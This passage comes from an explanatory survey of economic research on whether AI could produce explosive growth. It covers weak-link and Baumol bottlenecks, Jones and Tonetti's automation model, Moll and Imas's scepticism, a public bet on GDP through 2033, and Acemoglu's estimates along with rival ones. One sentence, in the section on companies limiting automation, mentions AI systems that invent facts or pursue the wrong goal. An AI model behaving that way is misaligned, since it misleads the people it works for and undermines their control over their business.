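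They also argue that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines kept improving. As machines became more productive, the return on saving would rise, giving people more and more reason to postpone consumption. Only a steadily declining willingness to wait as people got richer would outweigh that incentive. The argument is weaker when machines are expensive and do not improve. With A at 0.5, cutting the saving rate from 20 to 10 percent ends growth.

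### Regulation and the pace of automation

Governments could limit how much computing power is used to train AI, bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it, or restrict the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu take such regulation seriously because training the largest models requires so much hardware that inspectors could find it. But they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Cheaper chips and better software would make training affordable to more people every year, and the wealth and military power at stake would tempt governments to break any agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to work somewhat like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it.

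Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about a country that does not want the technology at home, or whose planning rules, though not written for AI, slow down the building of power stations and factories.

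Davidson replies that a single country without such restrictions would be enough, which is true eventually. If a country with a tenth of world output grew by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, world growth would start at under 6 percent and take about 12 years to reach 20 percent. The country would also have to find the land, energy and materials to expand, or persuade others to sell them.

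Companies might limit automation even if no law requires it. An AI system that invents facts or pursues the wrong goal harms its owner's business, so the owner may keep people in charge of important decisions.

Automation could also be too gradual to produce very fast growth. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12 percent growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it implausible that AI would take that long to get from its first visible effects on the economy to full automation. The widest gap between those two points that they found in published estimates is a factor of ten billion in training computation, and they expect better hardware, better software and higher spending to close it within 30 to 40 years. Over 40 years, the same rise in output averages 26 percent a year.

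Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if tasks are complements, automating a fixed number of them each year adds little to growth at first and an enormous amount towards the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. General-purpose robots are a plausible example of a technology that would arrive late. A slow start would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion, but most of the growth would depend on automating the tasks that are hardest for machines.

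## The case for faster growth held back by tasks that resist automation

If most of the growth arrives only when machines can do the hardest tasks, growth over the next few decades depends on how long those tasks resist automation. Several economists who expect AI to transform the economy think they will resist it for a long time. In slides from May 2026, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but thinks growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the hard tasks.

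### Weak links

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist uses the accident to explain a theory that Michael Kremer published in 1993. Jones calls parts like the O-rings weak links. In an economy, weak links are essential tasks that are hard to improve, so they limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

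Jones's main example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is one half, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

where s is software's share of spending and x is the factor by which the amount of software increases. As x grows, s/x shrinks to nothing and the whole expression approaches 1/(1 − s). With s at 2 percent, infinite software makes people about 2 percent richer. Merely doubling the amount of software would bring half of that gain.

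For any elasticity σ below one, the limit is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how much total output rises when some tasks become free and unlimited.

| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

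Weak links do not by themselves rule out very fast growth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and output becomes unlimited in tasks that account for 90 percent of spending, total output rises tenfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of about 12 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same change over the same period produces growth of only about 5 percent a year.

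Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the lower figure in the March 2026 draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They consider a case in which AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and so a third of GDP. If AI were infinitely productive at that work, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. They base the elasticity on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be too high for this purpose, because they include the effect of automating new tasks.

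However, the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the displaced workers did nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, they would double the labour there, and the gain would be nearly 50 percent instead of 19 percent.

Computers offer some evidence for low elasticities. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of American business income that goes to owners of information technology rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

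### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that uneven progress shifts spending towards whatever improves least. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The formula for an elasticity of substitution of one half gives almost exactly this result if people start by spending half their money on each. Writing's share of spending then drops from 50 percent to 1 percent, and speeding up writing further would add almost nothing to the economy.

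The same process can sharply slow a growth boom within a decade, even if technology keeps improving as quickly as ever. The earlier economy initially splits its spending equally between goods growing by 30 percent a year and goods growing by 2 percent, so total growth starts at 16 percent. If the elasticity is again one half, the fast-growing goods take only 23 percent of spending after five years, and growth falls to about 8 percent. After ten years they take 8 percent, and growth is a little over 4 percent.

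A central theme of Aghion, Jones and Jones's work on AI is that growth may be constrained by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Growth can stay high only if tasks that improve slowly keep becoming tasks that improve quickly.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much that movement has mattered. Their model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms use whichever is cheaper. In a bakery, machines might knead the dough while people decorate the cakes and serve customers. All the tasks are essential, so a better kneading machine cannot make up for a lack of staff at the counter.

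On the day a kneading machine becomes as cheap as a baker's time, switching to it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving and the baker barely does. In the model, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore

b + s_K × m

where b is the growth that would occur if machines improved only as fast as people, s_K is the capital share, and m is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate b at no more than −0.1 percent, the capital share at 35 percent, and m at 3.6 points or more. Together these give the actual TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of it came from machines.

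They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Spending on the machines' tasks would have shrunk as those tasks became cheap, and by 2023 the capital share would have been almost zero instead of 42 percent. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

These results depend on an unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines did in each decade. For private business as a whole, its estimates rise from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the estimated gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the explanation of past growth would fail.

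The estimates have also varied. Jones and Tonetti wrote in January 2026 that without further automation, essentially all TFP growth since 1950 would have vanished. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, credited automation with around half of economic growth, a broader measure than TFP growth.

### Two simulations of the future

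To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve the machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They assume that ideas get harder to find quite quickly, with returns to research (r) of only one third, well below the estimates for software. Growth still accelerates in both of their simulations, but at very different speeds.

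In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across American business, and growth takes most of the century to climb from 2 percent to about 3 percent. In Jones's slides from May, income per person in 2060 is only 15 percent higher than with steady growth. The figure was 19 percent in the January draft and 13 percent in the March draft.

In the other scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth is 4.7 percent at the start, 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13.0 percent by 2040, when income is 3.2 times what steady growth would have produced. In the March draft, growth in 2040 was just under 10 percent, and income became infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always required people. So a model known for its bottlenecks can produce the outcome described in the strong statement of the hypothesis.

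The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth that the United States did not have, so its dates are better read as years after all machines start improving like computers. If that improvement began now, growth would reach 13 percent in about 2046.

Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks makes little difference to growth at first. Jones and Tonetti compare three futures: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If machines improve only as they have in the past, the three paths look the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but falls to 0.5 percent a year if some tasks permanently remain human. That is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

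The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of all the feedback in one number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1 and the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population, which they set at 1 percent. In the fast simulation Φ is 2.06. In the slow one it is 0.95, which gives an eventual growth rate of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach it. If Φ were 0.80, the eventual rate would be only 4 percent. The data can hardly distinguish between these values, so the model is much more informative about the next few decades than about where growth ends up.

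Jones (2026) suggests that growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. The citation is to *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the published article. According to a note with the translation, Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic on June 30, 2026, and the company first made contact after the article was in proof.

### Moll and Imas on the next 15 years

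In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline is higher than the 3.5 percent the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress.

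Moll and Imas criticize forecasts of rapid growth, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. They suspect that people close to AI extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Even becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth would not jump overnight, it would have to exceed 16.6 percent in the later years to produce the same gains.

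This exercise is a useful check on careless numbers, but it tests intuition more than economics. Moll and Imas themselves show that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold.

Automation may take decades to spread across the whole economy. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Driverless cars completed a desert race run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Jobs also contain many tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans well can make the rest of their work more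 valuable.

Fast growth depends on continued high spending on whatever machines produce, which is Baumol's point. Moll and Imas write that spending could shift to messy jobs that machines can do only in part, services that people value for the human relationship, and physical inputs that remain scarce. Spending need not shift completely to slow growth. In the earlier example, growth fell from 16 percent to about 4 percent while people still spent 8 percent of their money on the fast-growing goods.

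**Faster growth needs buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it.** Most growth models take both for granted, because they assume that whatever people do not consume becomes new capital. But if wages stagnated while output soared, the owners of machines would have to buy or invest nearly all of the increase, and firms might hesitate to build factories without knowing who their customers would be. Growth could then stall even with plenty of saving, whereas Edhan and Hellman worried that automation could leave too little saving to finance itself.

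The case for faster growth assumes no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Weak links make this risk worse, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, while the benefits of AI have to wait for progress on many tasks at once. Jones points out that damage to a single link can be very costly, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

The evidence on returns to research doesn't settle whether automating research with AI would cause explosive technological progress. Very fast growth may not strictly require such progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30 percent growth with no technical progress, provided digital workers are cheap enough.

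Even so, a forecast is less likely to be right if it depends on several assumptions. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be only 17 percent. The actual chance could be a good deal higher because the assumptions are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would presumably also help to build robots and defend computer networks.

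### A bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of three separate bets, all at odds of four to one. Five people agreed to these terms on the social network X on August 15 and 16, 2026.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Expects no fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
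| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count. The parties use the official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and count only human beings in the population, even if statisticians later include AI systems. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter.

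The fast-growth side can win as soon as a qualifying figure appears. The other side can win only when the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 is published, which is due in early 2034. All payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. The bet relies on the reputations of the people involved, with no money held in escrow. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

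By November the betting had apparently grown. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's. In Hanson's own model, growth reaches 45 percent a year once computers take over all labour, so the disagreement here seems to be mostly about timing.

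At four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen therefore probably put the chance above 20 percent, and Moll and Ho probably put it below, but the odds don't show by how much. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave growth above 15 percent in any year before 2100 a 2.5 percent chance in their final forecast, which would have made Moll's side of the bet very attractive to them.

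The bet tests Moll and Imas's claim only loosely. Growth of 12 percent a year from 2030 onwards would refute the claim, but Moll would still win the bet. An explosion in growth in 2036 would fall within the period the claim covers but come too late for the bet. Money is also worth less to people who have just become much richer, so anyone who expects explosive growth has a reason to demand better odds than the true probability implies.

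### Replies to the weak-links calibration

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts that Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation is reasonable but finds little in their model that is specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January draft, but most of the objections still apply to the March draft.

In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. But they have always had that incentive, and its past effects are already part of the historical automation rate. Coey's objection works only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to overcome than before.

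Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI that improves AI, because it does not distinguish AI research from other research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek separate the two, and their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. AI may also change the research process, by helping scientists to search past work or choose better experiments. The results are very sensitive to such changes. If the exponent for past discoveries, φ, rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well past the threshold for unlimited acceleration.

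Another suggestion is to add digital workers as a separate input that companies could increase through investment. This might directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Moll and Imas argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million new workers. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has a more concrete objection. In July 2026, after hearing Jones speak, he predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation, because he expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. He thinks Jones's slow simulation implies a date in the 2040s or later. Once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti chose (0.2 in the draft McCluskey read) would hardly matter,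 and other limits, such as energy, would constrain growth instead.

McCluskey is right that the historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not show a recent change in the generality of AI. The evidence for such a change in physical work is thinner, because McCluskey relies on METR's measurements of the length of cognitive tasks that AI can complete and simply claims that the pattern carries over to physical ones. Robots as able as people would also have to be cheap, and factories would have to build them in enormous numbers within ten years.

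Much of this dispute comes down to how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as the capital share stays steady, output per worker grows at roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × a

where a is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 1.43 comes from an elasticity of 0.3. The formula leaves out other influences on TFP, which the simulations assume will fade.

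| Growth in output per worker | Remaining human tasks that machines must take over each year |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | about 3% |
| 10% | about 7% |
| 20% | about 14% |

The historical rate is 1.7 percent, and even the computer industry reached only 4.2 percent. Growth of 4 to 5 percent requires automation to proceed somewhat less than twice as fast as it has since 1950, and 20 percent growth requires it to sustain about eight times that pace. This fits the finding in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent acceleration if automation advances fast enough. It also gives some support to Moll and Imas's baseline, since a modest increase over the historical pace would be enough to reach it.

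Neither side can settle the matter with a model fitted to the past. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy warned that a model becomes less trustworthy the further people apply it from the setting it was designed to explain. Clancy was sceptical of explosive growth, but his warning applies equally to a model calibrated on earlier technologies such as tractors and spreadsheets.

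### Services that people want from other people

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, wiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, conducting delicate business negotiations and playing professional sport. These tasks are weak links for different reasons. A good enough robot would be able to wire a building, but spectators would still want to watch people compete, however good robots became. Jones adds that people may also choose to value art and music because other people are involved.

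A lasting preference of this kind would be a permanent weak link, ruling out infinite output but still allowing a long boom. Suppose that services only people can provide take 5 percent of spending today, and that the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one half. If the supply of these services stayed the same, unlimited production of everything else would raise total output at most 20-fold. An economy that reached that limit in 30 years would average growth of about 10.5 percent a year. If displaced workers doubled the supply of human services, the limit would double too.

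Nobody knows how strongly people prefer a human teacher, nurse or musician to a machine. The studies behind Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity measure how easily firms replace workers with machines, not how readily customers would accept machines in these roles. If most people would accept a cheap and excellent machine version, the elasticity would be above one and there would be no ceiling.

McCluskey thinks that sport and care for dementia patients might continue to be done by people, but sees neither as necessary for industry to expand. In that case, factories, power stations and robots could multiply at explosive rates while people spent most of their money on services provided by other people. GDP growth would then slow down despite the industrial explosion, because it weights each product by what people spend on it.

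## The case that AI adds little to growth over the next decade

Some economists expect far less from AI than Moll and Imas do. They think it will add so little over the next ten years that the effect would be hard to find in GDP figures, and they accept at most a one-time gain in output. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known estimate, that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over the decade. With that gain, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 22 percent over the decade would grow by about 23 percent. Karger and colleagues call Acemoglu's view the most sceptical in the literature.

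### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's inputs

The estimate rests on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. Suppose a bakery spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The bakery saves $1 in every $100 and can bake about 1 percent more bread. The software's sophistication matters only through the size of the saving. The theorem is exact only for small changes.

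Acemoglu therefore needs the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years and the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates each in two steps.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu weights their ratings by wages and finds that 20 percent of American labour tasks are exposed to AI. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that using AI would be worth the cost in only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Multiplying the two shares puts the figure at 4.6 percent of all tasks.

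For the saving, Acemoglu averages two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, and gets 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.064 percentage points of TFP growth a year. A draft from April 2024 had 0.71 percent and 0.07 points, which many people still quote.

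The estimated ten-year gain in TFP rises to about 0.9 percent if the calculation includes a third experiment, in which programmers gained more, or allows for cheaper chips. GDP rises somewhat more than TFP because firms invest in response. The main estimate is that GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, and the highest estimate is 1.56 percent. Acemoglu points out that this extra investment comes out of consumption, so it does not make people better off.

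The 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and no objective measure shows whether the work succeeded. Acemoglu supposes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent. This split is speculative, as Acemoglu admits, but it affects the estimate much less than the assumption that AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks. If AI made those tasks free and the people doing them moved to other work, output would rise by about 5 percent in an economy that needed all tasks in fixed proportions, and by about 10 percent in one with an elasticity of substitution of one half.

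### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the four inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the sceptical estimate. The share of tasks exposed to AI accounts for a factor of 3, the share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable for a factor of 2.2, and the labour saving for a factor of 1.5. The remaining input, labour's share of costs, comes from Acemoglu's draft. Combining the lowest values they consider reasonable gives 0.07 points, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

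Their change to the profitable share is the easiest to defend. The 23 percent figure describes AI at the prices of the time, and computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, Svanberg's scenarios imply that AI would be profitable in about half of exposed tasks within ten years. The exposed share of 60 percent is harder to defend. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, whereas two studies that rated tasks directly found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. With exposure at 20 percent and their other inputs unchanged, the result falls to 0.23 percentage points a year.

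Even researchers who use the same ratings disagree about how much work is exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) counts the top three groups as exposed and estimates that they account for 40 percent of labour income. Acemoglu counts only the top two because, according to Arnon, he took the middle group's score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the work.

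Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure but assumes the saving on labour grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. The model bases the pace of adoption on earlier workplace technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using ten years after launch. It projects that AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

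This is the clearest example of a one-time gain. Once adoption is complete, growth returns to its old rate plus a little under 0.04 percentage points. Even that remainder assumes that the sectors most exposed to AI will keep taking a larger share of the economy. This is debatable, because Baumol's cost disease would shift spending toward the less exposed sectors.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also replaces the 23 percent with a forecast of adoption. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) expect 30 percent of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did. They assume a gain of 30 percent on each exposed task and count it as a saving on capital as well as labour, because a task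 that takes less time also uses an office and a computer for less time.

| Estimate | Share exposed to AI | Share of that where AI comes into use | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.06 points of TFP a year |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 (about 0.15 points a year) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 points of TFP a year |
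| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | 50–80% in the most exposed sectors, 10–30% in the least | 30–60% | 30% of total cost | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity a year |

The OECD result looks the largest partly because it measures labour productivity, which also includes the effect of extra investment. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth*, gives a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity.

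Forecasts also differ by country. Filippucci and colleagues expect only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy. Cunningham's list of forecasts includes an International Monetary Fund study that adapts Acemoglu's method to Europe. The study finds a gain of about 1 percent over five years, and estimates that regulation could remove more than 30 percent of that gain. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) finds that countries that are slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports, though its central estimates for yearly growth in real income per person range from 0.1 to 0.95 points.

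Aghion and Bunel also check the formula by comparing AI with two earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, then fell to 1.4 percent. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent with information technology after 1995, then fell to 1.0 percent. If AI did as well as either, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for about a decade. This estimate is likely to be high because it rests on only two cases, both chosen from among the most successful technologies. But growth slowed after both booms, as it would after a one-time gain in productivity.

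### Inputs from 2023

All these estimates take their exposure figures largely from what AI could do in 2023. The experiments are just as old. The one on writing used ChatGPT-3.5, and one on programming used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code. Physical work hardly counts as exposed. In Arnon's figures, AI could do 75.5 percent of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, 8.9 percent in construction and 2.6 percent in building cleaning and maintenance.

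AI has since improved, and by METR's measurements the tasks it can complete have become more than 300 times as long in three years. The largest gain in Arnon's list of experiments was 56 percent, for programmers. Anthropic's engineers reported that their productivity had quadrupled, and even a doubling would far exceed 56 percent.

New inputs would raise the estimates a good deal. Suppose tasks making up 60 percent of the economy are exposed to AI, AI is profitable to use in 80 percent of them, and it cuts their labour cost by 75 percent, as a fourfold rise in productivity would. With labour at 57 percent of costs, the formula gives a gain of 21 percent over ten years, or a little under 2 points a year. That is about thirty times the sceptical estimate and would roughly double growth for a decade, but it would still fall far short of explosive growth.

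In a commentary for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu conceded that models might soon do much more than 4.6 percent of tasks, or might transform science, but thought neither likely. The commentary added that very few American companies were using AI and that it would spread slowly through the economy. In February 2026 Acemoglu gave an interview under the title *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*. By June Acemoglu's forecast was a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. The forecast has barely changed, although models have made the kind of progress that was supposed to change it. Keeping it makes sense only if firms adopt AI so slowly that its abilities hardly matter over ten years.

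Other recent estimates are higher. The OECD raised the top of its range for American labour productivity from 0.9 points in 2024 to 1.3 in 2025. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, counts investment in data, software and other intangible assets and expects up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a summary of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the accounting framework Acemoglu used to data on how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. People presumably turn to Claude for the tasks where it helps most, so this range may be too high for the economy as a whole.

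### What the formula leaves out

The formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI affected every task and removed all labour costs, the gain would be 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. But in an economy that needed no labour, machines could build more machines, and the formula would no longer apply. Hulten's theorem treats AI as a saving on the things people already make, so it is suitable for studying modest savings but not for predicting whether they will stay modest.

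Acemoglu describes four ways AI can raise productivity. His main estimate quantifies two of them, automating tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. The other two are creating new tasks and improving machines at tasks that are already automated. He leaves out such improvements because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is reasonable for the first years, but once AI has automated tasks, its further improvement at them will belong in this category. Jones and Tonetti credit nearly all American TFP growth since 1950 to this kind of improvement.

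The effects of new tasks and products are harder to estimate. Arnon excludes them, along with changes in quality, which could be for better or worse. Acemoglu thinks new tasks could add more to productivity than anything in his main estimate, but that some would do harm, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. He gives a very speculative example in which AI raises GDP by 2 percent but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. The example draws on a study in which social media users would have preferred that nobody used it.

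The most important omission from these estimates is AI's effect on research. Acemoglu sets it aside because large scientific advances from AI seem unlikely to him within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out of their numbers, but expect it to raise the growth rate permanently by an amount they cannot estimate. They caution that ideas alone are not enough, since AI can propose millions of new materials but people must still test them in a laboratory. They add that their estimate could be too high because the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI needs could keep out new firms that would otherwise innovate.

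### Ten years and the longer run

A small gain over ten years is compatible with almost any later outcome. In the earlier example, where output becomes infinite in year 100, output after ten years is only 1.1 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. That gain is within the range of Acemoglu's main estimate for GDP and below Arnon's estimate. Someone could accept both papers and still believe the strong statement, though neither paper provides evidence for it.

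Economic models also help explain why the effect might start small. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as with the kneading machine, the gain from automating a task builds up only after the switch. Firms may also have to reorganise before they benefit. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a single rotating shaft. Productivity rose only after each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor around the work.

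Much of the apparent conflict with the bolder positions therefore comes from addressing different questions. Acemoglu asks what AI much like that of 2023 will do for existing kinds of work by the mid-2030s, while Trammell and Korinek ask what would happen to growth if machines could do everything, without predicting when they will.

Some forecasts contradict the sceptical estimate. Acemoglu cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which baseline output doubles within ten years. The consulting firm McKinsey expects AI and other automation to add up to 3.4 percentage points a year to growth in rich countries over a similar period. If either forecast is right, the sceptical estimate is far too low, and GDP figures should show this by the mid-2030s.

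## What the long history of growth suggests

A forecast that output will double in ten years sounds absurd next to the last 150 years of American growth, but less so next to the last 10,000 years of world growth. Davidson compares the two records. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. Growth in world output first reached 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Another would bring explosive growth of 30 percent a year. Choosing which record to use for forecasting requires explaining why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up.

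### More people, more ideas

The usual account combines two old arguments. Malthus held that in poor societies better technology feeds more people and leaves each of them about as poor as before. Other economists pointed out that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model. Output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land. For any level of technology, only one population size leaves people at the income where births just balance deaths. If land earns a third of income, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. Kremer also assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many others there are, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Together these give

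growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

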